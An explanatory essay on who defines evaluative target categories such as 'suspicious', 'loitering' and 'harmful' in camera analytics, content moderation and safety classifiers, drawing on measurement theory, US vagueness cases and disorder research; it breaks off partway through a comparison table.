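# Who defines "suspicious," "disorderly" and "harmful" in automated detectors

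## What a target category is and who shapes it

An automated detector is a program that scores a video clip, a post or a prompt and raises an alert if the score passes a set threshold. Its target category is whatever its makers want it to find. Some targets are fairly plain, such as a license plate, but the disputes are mostly about targets like "suspicious behavior", "disorderly conduct" or "harmful content". These terms are evaluative, which means that using them condemns what they describe. A descriptive term, such as "standing by the ticket machine", only reports it. A camera can time how long someone stands by a ticket machine, but a person has to decide whether that is suspicious, and usually does so before the camera goes live. Courts have long worried about laws with words this vague, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the judgment in such words from the description.

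Such detectors are used in three main settings. One is video analytics, software that raises alerts from camera footage. Transport for London's *Smart Station End of PoC Report* describes its trial at Willesden Green Underground station, where detection models analysed images from the existing cameras and sent notifications to staff. The trial ran from October 2022 to September 2023 and produced more than 44,000 alerts, 19,000 of which went to station staff in real time, according to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*.

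Platform moderation works on what users post. If someone calls a stranger a parasite under a cooking video, the comment may get a high score, and the platform may hide it or pass it to a human moderator. The result depends on the platform. *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of YouTube videos labeled by experts, crowdworkers and a language model, notes that platforms share no consistent criteria for detecting harm.

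A safety classifier (also called a guard model or guardrail) runs alongside a language model and checks whether a prompt, an answer or an image breaks a set of rules. People with different intentions can type the same prompt. Most people who ask a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident, but a few might not.

### From the word to the measurement

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows terms from the social sciences that help describe how a word like "suspicious" becomes something a detector can flag. A "construct" is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or risk of reoffending. People can observe related things, such as incomes, test scores and arrests. An "operationalization" is the set of observable features, rules or labels that stands in for the construct in practice,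 and choosing one always requires assumptions.

Even measuring height requires a few decisions, such as whether shoes count and how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair. Once people settle these, repeating the measurement resolves most of the remaining uncertainty. Each reading is the true height plus a small error, and if the errors center on zero, the average of many readings converges on the true height. Repetition doesn't help if the ruler measures something other than height.

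Jacobs and Wallach's main examples are of this second kind. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in the US justice system, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." But some arrests are false and many crimes lead to no arrest, so the score partly reflects where and whom the police arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other tools might not expose the problem, because any tool that also relies on arrests would probably give similar scores. In health care, models that pick patients for extra help have used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Patients with poor access to care cost less, however sick they are. In one such model, only 18% of the patients picked were Black.

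People hold conflicting understandings of some concepts, and no single operationalization can capture them all. Jacobs and Wallach think it more practical to state which understanding a system uses than to wait for everyone to agree on one. They also argue that disputes that look technical are often about values. Critics of COMPAS showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both sides had correct figures but different ideas of fairness, and no tool like COMPAS can satisfy both ideas when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

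Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. Their running example, measuring how much text in a language model's output demeans social groups, is close to the work of a safety classifier. The first level, the background concept, covers every group and every sense of "demean". The second, the systematized concept, is an explicit definition. A team might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and decide to add up the occurrences. The third level is the measurement instruments, which include the instructions to annotators and any classifier, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

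Keeping the second level separate from the third matters largely because it affects who can take part. A policymaker or a member of one of the chosen groups can challenge a written definition much more easily than a trained model. A colleague who reads the list of patterns might notice that it leaves out common slurs, which is a fault in the definition that careful labeling will not fix.

An operationalization that works in one place can also fail in another, even when nobody disputes the concept. In *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk*, Mishara, Bardon and Dupont (2016) had observers code recordings of 60 people who attempted suicide in the Montreal metro, looking for seven easily observable behaviors and five that required interpretation, such as "anxious" behavior. Pacing between the platform edge and the wall was one of the warning signs in Montreal, but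 *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* reports that it was uncommon in Stockholm and recommends training surveillance systems on local behavior.

### Loitering as a worked example

Many products go straight from a word such as "loitering" to something a camera can measure. *Identifying Loitering Behavior With Trajectory Analysis* (2024), a study of thermal camera footage, defines loitering as remaining in an area "without obvious purpose", but then measures direction, pace and dwell time (how long a person stays in a place), not purpose. ONVIF's *Analytics Service Spec*, a common specification for network cameras, defines loitering as a person staying inside a polygon drawn on the picture for more than a set number of seconds.

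Suppose the zone covers a bus stop, and that the clock restarts whenever someone leaves.

| Person at the stop | Longest unbroken stay | N = 10 seconds | N = 5 minutes | N = 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman walking through | 6 seconds | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| Man reading the timetable | 40 seconds | alert | no alert | no alert |
| Thief cutting a bicycle lock | 90 seconds | alert | no alert | no alert |
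| Drug dealer who keeps leaving and returning | 4 minutes | alert | no alert | no alert |
| Passenger waiting for a bus | 8 minutes | alert | alert | no alert |
| Teenager whose friend is late | 25 minutes | alert | alert | alert |
| Man with nowhere else to go | 3 hours | alert | alert | alert |

The rule flags nearly everybody when the threshold is ten seconds. At twenty minutes, it flags only two people, neither of whom has done anything wrong, and misses the thief and the dealer. No threshold in between works well, because any threshold short enough to flag the thief also flags the passenger.

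*Recognition of Human Activity in Metro Transit Spaces* (Gasser, Bird and Papanikolopoulos, 2004) describes a system built to watch a bus stop for drug dealing. Officials at Minnesota's Metro Transit had told the researchers that the central sign of dealing was staying at a stop for a long time, so the system used length of stay to detect dealing. Dealers can leave and come back, which defeats a simple timer, so the researchers added a step that recognized returning people by the colors of their head, torso and legs. This step was right 82% of the time on 106 images of 21 people, and it confused people who dressed alike. The experiments tested tracking and recognition, but not whether the people who stayed longest were dealing drugs.

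Small design choices in the timer also affect who is caught up in an alarm. According to the manual for Loitering Guard, software from the camera maker Axis, leaving the zone resets a person's timer, while entering an "exclude area" only pauses it. When two people stand close together, the software may treat them as one object and assign it the longer of their two times. Someone who walks up to a waiting person to ask a question can therefore be included in an alarm triggered by that person's wait.

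Manufacturers also fix the range of times a customer can set as the threshold for loitering. Hikvision's *Loitering Detection* instructions allow 1 to 10 seconds, so a customer who follows them cannot set a threshold long enough to avoid flagging a passenger waiting for a bus. Milesight's *Loitering* page allows 3 seconds to 30 minutes. Irisity's *Loitering Detection* has two thresholds. The software must detect an object of the chosen type with a confidence score above a set level, 0.5 by default, and the object must stay for a set time, 5 seconds by default.

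Systems differ on whether a loiterer moves, so a person standing still can be flagged by one and missed by another. *TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026), a research system with hand-set thresholds, requires at least 150 consecutive frames of near stillness, which is six seconds at 25 frames a second. Hanwha Vision's *Loitering Detection Failure in IVA Area* explains that a Hanwha camera can stop tracking a person who stands still for a while, in which case it sends no loitering alert.

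A long stay can also count as something good. *A Case Study in Responsible AI-Assisted Video Solutions* (2026) reports on a public market where researchers drew a polygon around the seating, timed how long people stayed inside it, and took a long stay as a sign of engagement.

### Who shapes the category

Several people have a hand in a target category before it produces an alert. Roughly in the order in which they act, they are:

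1. The legislator or customer, who decides what the detector is for. The Minnesota Department of Transportation sponsored the bus stop project, and officials at Metro Transit supplied the theory of how dealers behave.
2. The policy writer, who turns that aim into written rules, the policy. For *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), a study of synthetic harmful comments, the researchers wrote the rule themselves: a comment is harmful if it directly or indirectly undermines people's safety, dignity or ability to take part in a discussion in good faith.
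3. The dataset builder, who picks the examples and the labels on offer. The team behind *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) kept the most frequent categories in an existing database, merged some that were close, and allowed one label per item. A post that both insults and defrauds its readers has to go under one heading.
4. The rater, who labels the examples. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* had five, recruited through university community boards, all fluent in English and used to forums like Reddit, at $12 an hour. Two language models judged comments by the same definition.
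5. Whoever combines the labels. If three raters out of five call a comment harmful, somebody has to choose whether three is enough. Wallach and colleagues count this step as a measurement instrument in its own right.
6. The operator, who draws the zone or sets the threshold on site.
7. Sometimes the end user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) proposes moderation in which language models playing a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist assess content with guidance tailored to the individual user. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) also pursues personalized detection, though its researchers had already put spam and expressions of anger or despair under "harmful".

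Standards bodies and manufacturers don't have a single place in this order. The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2024) treats loitering as a "scenario" made up of simpler activities, such as stopping and starting, and sets out how to test for it. A manufacturer that wants a good grade has a reason to build its detector around the test's version of loitering. The people being filmed are not on the list unless they also hold one of the other roles.

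### Counting errors and agreement

Suppose 1,000 people pass through the bus stop zone in a day, and 20 of them belong to the target category according to the ground truth, the labels that the testers treat as correct. The detector raises an alert on 50 people, and 15 of those alerts are right. The other 35 are false positives. The 5 people in the category that it missed are false negatives. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. That is poor, although the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the 980 people outside the category. When the target is rare, even a small error rate among everyone else can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Changing the settings usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In its rule for abandoned objects, ONVIF notes that higher sensitivity brings more true positives and more false ones.

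What counts as a false positive depends on the ground truth. During the London trials, children walking close behind their parents set off alerts for possible fare evasion, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. Those alerts were correct if the target was two people walking close together, but wrong if it was fare evasion. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people often treat measurements as ground truth and forget the assumptions behind them. A detector could score well against labels like "walked close together" while its operator believes it finds fare dodgers.

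AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random item from the target category scores higher than a random item from outside it. If two harmful comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless comment. The harmful comment scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision if the target is rare.

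The remaining measures concern raters. Two people label the same 100 comments. They agree that 10 are harmful and 80 harmless, and each of them calls harmful 5 comments that the other calls harmless. Raw agreement is 90%. But each rater says "harmless" 85% of the time, so they would often agree by luck: the chance of agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.745. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

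kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Now suppose the raters agree that 90 comments are harmless but never agree that one is harmful, with the same 5 disagreements each way. Raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa falls to about −0.05.

Krippendorff's alpha instead divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random, then subtracts the result from 1. In the first example, the raters disagree on 10% of comments and shuffling would give about 25.6%, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256, again about 0.61. Researchers tend to prefer alpha when there are more than two raters, when some raters skipped items, or when the labels form a scale from mild to severe. Neither figure measures whether the raters were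 right. Five people from similar backgrounds may all miss the same insult and so agree closely.

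## How law and human observers treat "disorderly" and "suspicious"

Police officers judged people "suspicious" or "disorderly" long before software did, and US courts have struck down several laws for leaving that judgment entirely to the officer. The courts rely on the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Under this doctrine, a criminal law can be struck down if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if police can enforce it more or less as they please.

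### Three laws that left the definition to the police

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) concerned a Florida city's vagrancy ordinance. Its list of vagrants included "habitual loafers", "disorderly persons", "common night walkers" and people "wandering or strolling around from place to place without any lawful purpose". A conviction could bring 90 days in jail.

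Four of the eight people convicted, two white women and two Black men, were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub when police arrested them for "prowling by auto", which was not on the ordinance's list. The officers said the car had stopped near a used-car lot with a history of break-ins, and denied that the mix of races had influenced them. In another incident, officers told two men to get out of their car in a driveway, then charged one with loitering because he was standing in the driveway.

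The Court found that the ordinance failed in both ways. It criminalized ordinary activities, such as walking at night when sleepless or spending time at a golf club that sells alcohol. It also set no standards for the police, so poor people, dissenters and idlers might have to live however the local police thought proper. The justices added that no legislature could validly direct the police to arrest all "suspicious" persons. Yet the opinion cites FBI figures showing an average of about 83,000 arrests a year for "suspicion" from 1968 to 1970, on top of about 102,000 for vagrancy.

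The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California disorderly conduct statute that made it an offense to loiter or wander "without apparent reason or business" and then refuse to identify oneself and account for one's presence when an officer asked. State courts had read this as requiring "credible and reliable" identification. Police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years, but prosecutors charged him only twice and won one conviction. Levy's short entry on the case, also titled *Kolender v. Lawson*, includes a fact the opinion omits: Lawson was a law-abiding Black man with unconventional clothes and grooming, and police often harassed him when he walked in white neighborhoods.

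When asked how someone could satisfy the statute, California's lawyers said that a jogger without papers might only have to give a name and address, or might have to answer questions about the route, depending on the officer. The statute was defective because it left that choice to the officer. The Court held that a legislature's duty to set "minimal guidelines" for the police is a more important part of the vagueness doctrine than its duty to give citizens notice.

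Under Chicago's 1992 loitering ordinance, an officer who saw a group loitering and reasonably believed that one of them was a gang member had to order all of them to disperse. Anyone who disobeyed was guilty, whether or not they were a gang member. The ordinance defined loitering as remaining "in any one place with no apparent purpose". Police issued more than 89,000 dispersal orders and made more than 42,000 arrests in three years, according to *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), in which the U.S. Supreme Court found the ordinance unconstitutionally vague.

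The word "apparent" caused trouble because it left the officer on the scene to judge whether someone had a purpose, and the officer could decide that chatting or enjoying a cool breeze was too frivolous to count. The Illinois Supreme Court had already pointed out that an observer would rarely see the purpose of someone waiting to hail a taxi or standing in a doorway to avoid the rain. The definition also excluded many of the people the city most wanted to catch, since a gang openly marking its territory has an obvious purpose. One trial judge imagined gang members playing basketball while they waited for a drug delivery. Police would have to leave them alone, but could disperse a group sitting in the park talking about their futures.

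Chicago's police department had tried to limit officers' discretion with internal rules that set criteria for gang membership and confined enforcement to areas that the city kept secret. City officials had told the council that such limits belonged in police policy, not in the ordinance. The Court disagreed, partly because a person arrested outside those areas could not use the internal rules as a defense.

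The city also argued the ordinance worked. Gang-related homicides fell 26% in 1995, its last year in force, and rose 11% the next year. But they fell 19% in 1997, when the ordinance was still suspended. The justices thought too many things affect violence for anyone to draw a firm conclusion.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested wording that would have survived: remaining in a place with no apparent purpose other than to control an area, intimidate others from entering it or conceal illegal activities. State courts had upheld loitering laws that required something more than loitering, such as an intent to deal drugs. An officer applying O'Connor's version would know what to look for but would still have to interpret what people are doing.

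Chicago's wording is almost the same as "without obvious purpose," the phrase used in the thermal-camera study described earlier. Replacing such words with a timer removes the officer's discretion over who counts as a loiterer, since the same time limit applies to everyone in the zone. The timer would still flag the man sheltering from the rain if he stays long enough. People also still use discretion when they choose the zone and the time limit, and when they decide which alerts to act on. The vagueness doctrine wouldn't apply directly to these choices, because it concerns laws that punish people and an alert is not itself a punishment. If an officer responds to the alert by stopping someone, however, a different rule applies.

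### Reasons for a stop

Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may briefly detain a person on reasonable suspicion, which requires less evidence than an arrest. The officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with rational inferences from them, reasonably warrant the intrusion (language the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Kolender*). Like the vagrancy laws, the test leaves "suspicious" undefined, but it requires the officer to give reasons that a judge can examine afterwards.

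An officer's reasons for a stop can be thin. One officer who had stopped Lawson testified that it was late and the street was isolated and close to a high-crime area. Another mentioned burglaries by unknown persons in the general area. These facts are specific, but they were true of anyone walking there. The Court decided the case on vagueness and did not rule on whether these reasons were good enough.

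Legal scholars have also considered whether scanning by camera software is itself a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts have generally held that people can expect little privacy in what they do in public. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article, argues that this reasoning doesn't fit software that turns every person and object in the picture into searchable data. An officer can use such software to find every man carrying an umbrella, then trace one man's earlier movements across a city's cameras. The article likens this to the long-term digital tracking in the Supreme Court cases *Carpenter v. United States* and *United States v. Jones*, and concludes that citywide video analytics is a search. It adds that no federal or state law regulates video analytics in general, which leaves the rules to local policy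 and police practice.

If a court accepted that argument, police might need a warrant even to run the software. If it did not, the *Terry* test would still govern what an officer may do after an alert, and the alert's content would matter a great deal. "Person moving in an empty park at 2 a.m." is a specific fact, though the officer would still have to explain why it suggests a crime. An alert that reports only an unusual pattern seems much weaker, because the officer can't articulate any fact except that the software flagged it. Even an alert for a named behavior can mislead. The article points out that telling an assault from a bear hug depends on context, which makes software that identifies behavior more prone to error than software that identifies objects.

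### The case for policing disorder

The vagrancy cases limited how police could deal with disorder, but they did not settle whether police should try. In "Broken Windows", a 1982 *Atlantic Monthly* article, James Wilson and George Kelling argued that disorder and serious crime are linked "in a kind of developmental sequence". Sampson and Raudenbush (2005), in *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder*, quote the central passage, in which someone abandons a house, weeds grow and a window gets smashed. Adults stop scolding rowdy children, who become rowdier. Families move out, teenagers gather outside the corner store and refuse to leave, and people start drinking on the street.

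Wilson and Kelling claimed that at this point many residents will believe crime is rising and change how they behave, though serious crime is not inevitable. Once residents withdraw, fewer people are left to keep order informally. As Sampson and Raudenbush (2001) summarize the reasoning in *Disorder in Urban Neighborhoods*, graffiti and public drinking also suggest to would-be offenders that nobody in the area cares what happens. If this is right, police who deal with small disorders early may prevent large ones.

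The argument has considerable merit, because litter, drunkenness and menacing groups are far more common than robbery, and residents live with them every day. People who testified before Chicago's city council said they were afraid because of gangs on their streets. The justices who struck down the city's ordinance did not doubt this testimony, but they objected that the ordinance also covered everyone else standing around.

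*Dissecting Disorder Perceptions* (Janssen, Oberwittler and Gerstner, 2019) reviews the research and finds strong evidence that disorder and fear go together in both the United States and Europe, but very little support for the central claim that disorder increases crime. Studies of abandoned properties, however, do suggest that this kind of disorder causes crime.

One reason for the doubt is that many studies asked the same residents about both disorder and fear, and frightened people report more disorder than their neighbors on the same block. The two answers may therefore be correlated even if conditions on the street have no effect on fear. Gau and Pratt (2010) raise the more basic problem that survey measures of disorder and crime may be barely distinguishable. If residents don't distinguish the two, a correlation between them is poor evidence that one causes the other.

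### Perceived and observed disorder

In "Seeing Disorder" (2004), Sampson and Raudenbush tried to separate what residents reported from what was on the street. They used 1995 interviews with 3,585 Chicago residents in almost 500 census block groups of about 1,300 people each. Residents rated litter, graffiti, vacant housing, public drinking, drug dealing and groups loitering as a big problem, somewhat of a problem or not a problem. Of those interviewed, 27% called loitering a big problem.

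Meanwhile, observers drove very slowly down every street in these areas, filming both sides and keeping a log. Trained coders later reviewed a random sample of the tapes, following explicit rules so that other researchers could repeat the exercise. The researchers then added census data on poverty and race, and police records of violent crime.

For a given level of observed disorder, the residents perceived more of it in neighborhoods where more people were poor, Black or Latino. On its own, observed disorder accounted for 73% of the variation between neighborhoods in perceived disorder. When the researchers added each neighborhood's racial, ethnic and economic makeup, the link between perceived disorder and observed physical disorder disappeared, and the link with observed social disorder fell by half.

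Black residents reported less disorder than white residents of the same block group, but all groups, including Black residents, perceived more disorder as the Black share of the neighborhood rose. The increase was steepest among Latinos. Simple hostility toward Black people doesn't explain this pattern well. Sampson and Raudenbush think that people of every race have absorbed a stereotype linking Black neighborhoods with disorder, and use it to fill in what they can't see.

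Another possibility is that residents knew about disorder the cameras missed. Filming took place only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., which left out late-night drinking and fights. If these were more common in poor or Black neighborhoods, the statistical model would have attributed residents' perceptions to the area's makeup when they reflected real disorder. To test this, the researchers used a 2002 survey of 725 community leaders who worked in the neighborhoods but lived elsewhere. The Black share of a neighborhood predicted how much disorder the leaders perceived, even after the researchers controlled for observed disorder and the residents' own answers. Residents would presumably know about fights at night, so this result makes missing footage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

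Results elsewhere are mixed. According to Janssen and colleagues, the concentration of minorities was also the strongest neighborhood-level predictor of the gap between perceived and observed disorder in Seattle. In Baltimore, and in England and Wales, economic disadvantage predicted the gap but ethnic makeup did not. In Philadelphia, ethnic makeup mattered for social disorder but not physical disorder. A laboratory experiment in Taiwan came closer to isolating the cause. People were more likely to call a street disorderly when the picture showed lower-class migrants than when the same picture showed native residents.

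Janssen and colleagues studied 140 neighborhoods in two German cities and found that the effect of minority concentration depended on residents' contact with other ethnic groups and their attitudes toward migrants. Personal attitudes therefore seem to matter more there than the Chicago results suggest.

Their review also gives correlations between perceived and observed disorder, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

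| City | Physical disorder | Social disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Chicago | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Hamburg | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Some studies found much weaker correlations, down to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even a correlation of 0.66 means they share less than half. The 73% in Chicago isn't directly comparable because it came from a model that combined both kinds of observed disorder. In Baltimore and Hamburg, residents and observers agreed much more on physical disorder, such as litter, than on social disorder, such as loitering. This is a problem for a detector of disorderly behavior because its targets are mostly social.

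Even trained observers record disorder differently. Hoeben, Steenbeek and Pauwels (2018), in *Measuring Disorder*, analyzed observations of things such as cigarette butts and loitering adults on 1,422 street segments in 253 neighborhoods in and around The Hague. Because different observers had covered different streets, some of the apparent differences between neighborhoods were really differences between observers. Researchers who ignore this will overestimate how much neighborhoods differ. They will also underestimate the link between disorder and crime when they compare streets and overestimate it when they compare neighborhoods. Hoeben and colleagues recommend using a minimum number of observers, training them extensively and recording their urban backgrounds.

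### People watching cameras

Camera operators have a harder task than the Chicago observers, who only had to record what was there. *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice* (2024) describes the operator's job as noticing hostile intentions in time for someone to intervene.

Training seems to make CCTV operators agree more with one another. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013) showed real CCTV clips to trained operators and untrained people, and tracked their eyes while they rated how suspicious each scene was. The operators were more consistent than the novices, both in where they looked and in how they rated the scenes.

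This agreement could mean that operators learn to recognize early signs of trouble, or that they pick up the same habits from the same instructors and colleagues. In the second case, they might agree just as closely about a harmless teenager. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from consistency alone; they need to know what the people on the screen went on to do or what they were carrying. The difference matters if developers use operators' ratings as ground truth.

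*The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (2025), a review of research on threat detection, describes an experiment in which police and untrained observers tried to tell from behavior whether someone was hiding an object, and whether it was a firearm, an unstable device or a handkerchief. Both groups did poorly and struggled to name specific behaviors that gave the hiders away. The review concludes that a few reliable cues are unlikely to distinguish people who are concealing something from people who are not.

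Another experiment in the review compared CCTV operators with laypeople on a standard test of reading body language without sound. The laypeople averaged 0.72 and the operators 0.71.

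## Turning "suspicious behavior" into events a camera system can flag

Observers often struggle to name the behavior that makes someone look suspicious, but the developer of a camera system has to define what it should flag. The four main ways to do this are to write rules about where and how people move, train a model on labeled examples of particular events, train it on ordinary footage and flag whatever differs, or let the user type a description. Each method lets different people decide what counts as suspicious.

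### Rules about place, time, direction and speed

Hand-set rules test a person's track, which is their line of positions over time. The software builds it by finding each person in a frame and matching them to the same person in the next frame. If someone covers 2 meters in half a second, they are moving at 4 meters per second, and a "running" rule with a limit of 3 meters per second raises an alert, whether they are a thief or a commuter late for a train.

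*The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists detection rules that vendors advertised. Besides loitering, these covered entering a forbidden zone, moving in the wrong direction, leaving or removing an object, lying motionless on the floor, and following someone through a secure door on that person's pass. Honeywell offered separate alarms for a person starting to run and a person stopping.

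The manufacturer decides which tests the system offers, and the customer chooses among them, draws the zones and sets the limits. Vendors tend to stress the customer's part. Microsoft built New York's Domain Awareness System with the city's police, and a Microsoft executive described the alerts as "based on the rules that you put into the system." That description is accurate for zones and limits, but a customer can't choose a test that nobody programmed or a time limit outside the range the manufacturer allows.

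Some of these rules barely depend on the idea of suspicion. A person lying on a station floor probably needs help whatever the reason, and nobody should be walking on the tracks. Rules become a problem when they are used as a proxy for intention, as the loitering rule is.

### Lists of labeled events

Fighting and shoplifting are hard to define as rules about a tracked person's movements, so researchers collect examples and train a model to recognize them. The best-known collection is UCF-Crime, which Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah released in 2018. It has 13 classes of anomaly: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accident, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. The researchers chose these because they significantly affect public safety.

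Ten annotators searched YouTube and LiveLeak for each class by name, in several languages. They threw out pranks, news reports, compilations, edited videos, handheld footage and videos in which the anomaly was unclear. This left 950 videos with an anomaly, and they added 950 normal ones. *TAU-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the anomalous videos total 64 hours.

Many entries on the list are legal conclusions, even though they look more objective than "suspicious". Taking a phone from a table is stealing only if the phone belongs to somebody else, and a person climbing through a window may live there. The annotators often had to rely on the uploader's claim that a video showed a burglary. "Arrest" is a strange entry because the police do it, and a model trained on this list would treat it as an anomaly alongside arson.

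The training labels also apply to a whole video, without marking the seconds in which the crime happens. Sultani and colleagues cut each video into 32 segments and had the model score every segment. They then compared the highest score in an anomalous video with the highest score in a normal one:

loss = max(0, 1 − highest anomalous score + highest normal score)

If the two scores are 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.7, and training adjusts the model to widen the gap. The full loss has two other terms that favor scores that are smooth over time and mostly low. Nothing in the training specifies which features define a burglary, so the model may rely on a forced door, or on darkness and an empty street if those are more common in the burglary videos.

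Other teams use different lists. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the number of anomaly types ranges from 5 in a small pedestrian dataset to 55 in MSAD, which covers crime, traffic and accidents. Their own benchmark has 49. People labeled some candidate videos as normal, ambiguous or "absolute" anomalies, and a filter trained on those labels cut the candidates from 4,448 to 2,792. Human checks reduced these to 1,118, and annotators discarded any video whose ambiguity they couldn't resolve. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs correct answers, but a detector that does well on these videos has had little exposure to ambiguous cases, such as a man who might be breaking into a car or might have lost his keys.

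### Departure from footage declared normal

In a third approach, developers don't list bad events but train a model only on footage they consider normal, often by having it predict the next frame. The model predicts scenes that resemble this footage better than unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error can serve as an anomaly score. Stanley calls this the "deviation approach".

The UCSD Pedestrian dataset, from the University of California, San Diego, uses footage from cameras overlooking campus walkways. The training footage contains only people walking. The events labeled as anomalies in the test footage include bicycles, skateboarders, small carts, people walking across the walkway or on the grass beside it, and a few people in wheelchairs. A bicycle moves faster than a pedestrian and has a different shape, so a model trained on the walking footage predicts it badly. This raises the anomaly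 score, and the dataset's labels count the resulting alert as correct.

ShanghaiTech, a larger campus dataset, puts bicycles in the same category as chasing and brawling. The researchers needed events that were rare, visible and easy to label, and bicycles on a walkway met those criteria. Their inclusion doesn't mean the researchers thought cyclists were dangerous. The problem arises when someone buys a detector that does well on these datasets and takes "anomaly" to mean "threat".

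Whoever chooses the normal footage decides what counts as abnormal, and can easily do so without noticing. If the San Diego cameras had overlooked a bicycle path, cyclists would have been normal and a person on foot might have been the anomaly. A station operator who trains a system on a month of weekday footage has in effect defined weekend football fans as abnormal. Somebody also has to decide how large an error must be before the system flags it.

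Stanley objects that researchers write about "abnormal" and "deviant" behavior without seeming to notice that singling out unusual people is what an oppressive, conformist society does. The objection is strong when an alert brings a police officer, but being unusual doesn't have to count against anyone. The shoe company New Balance filmed people in a New York neighborhood to learn what they typically wore, then displayed photos of unusually dressed passersby on a billboard with the words "Exception Spotted", which was meant as a compliment.

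### Definitions typed at run time

Both kinds of trained detector apply a fixed definition of what is abnormal, but Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-Guided Open-World Video Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* that users' definitions vary with the situation. A hospital may want to know about unmasked visitors during a flu outbreak but not afterwards. A pedestrian on the road is normal in most crime datasets, but an emergency on a freeway.

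An ordinary detector learns to label video as normal or abnormal from the footage alone. Suppose Hospital A has an outbreak on 80% of the days in its training footage, while Hospital B has one on 10%. A model trained at A learns that an unmasked visitor is abnormal with a probability of 0.8, which is badly wrong at B. The researchers call this mismatch concept drift. Their detector, LaGoVAD, learns to label video using both the footage and the definition of abnormal. For a given definition, with or without an outbreak, the right label for an unmasked visitor is the same in both hospitals.

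LaGoVAD works roughly as follows:

1. The user supplies a list of events, each as a name or a short description.
2. One part of the model turns the video frames into numerical features, and another does the same for the text. Both come from CLIP, an existing model trained to match images with captions.
3. A further part combines the two sets of features.
4. The model gives each moment of the video an anomaly score and a probability for each event on the list.

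During training, the model is given event names in some batches and descriptions in others, and a video counts as normal if the description doesn't belong to it. This requires far more varied examples than older datasets contain, so the researchers built PreVAD, with 35,279 videos (11,979 of them abnormal) in 35 categories. They used other AI models to automate much of the cleaning and annotation. Web clips tend to show little besides the anomaly, so they also trained LaGoVAD on longer videos stitched together from similar clips, in which the anomaly takes up less of the time.

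The researchers openly state that their argument assumes the video and the definition together fully determine the label. This is reasonable for masks, but much less so if the user types "acting suspiciously", because two people can read the same words, watch the same clip and disagree. Users can change the category by typing a new definition, but typing it doesn't make a vague category precise.

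*ESOM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, rewrites vague wording. Before any video arrives, a language model converts the user's text into a table that describes, for each event, what counts, what looks similar but doesn't count, and when the event starts and ends. For "smoking", the table might exclude a person chewing a pen. The language model also replaces the event's name with a neutral label, such as a letter, so that the word's associations influence the verdict less. A second model, for images and text, then goes through the video in short overlapping windows and writes down what it finds. ESOM turns those answers into a score for each frame.

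The language model that does the rewriting helps define the category. A guard who types "loitering" has probably not considered whether it includes someone waiting for a taxi, and the model may decide that in the column of exclusions, where the guard could at least read it. General-purpose language models can also judge doorbell videos without a list of events.

To test a system like this, researchers need videos whose correct label changes with the definition. The earlier paper switched whole categories on and off to produce five definitions, some of which excluded explosions. The ESOM paper calls this unrealistic. Its benchmark, OpenDef-Bench, has 770 surveillance videos and 1,492 samples, or about two per video, and a video can be abnormal under one definition and normal under another. The definitions differ mostly on minor matters such as smoking or jaywalking. This is closer to what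 customers are likely to want, but the researchers still decided in advance which events are open to dispute.

### Choosing between the four

| Approach | Who decides | What an outsider can check | What it can find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set rules | Manufacturer and customer | The zones and limits | Only what place, time and motion can express | Setting up each camera |
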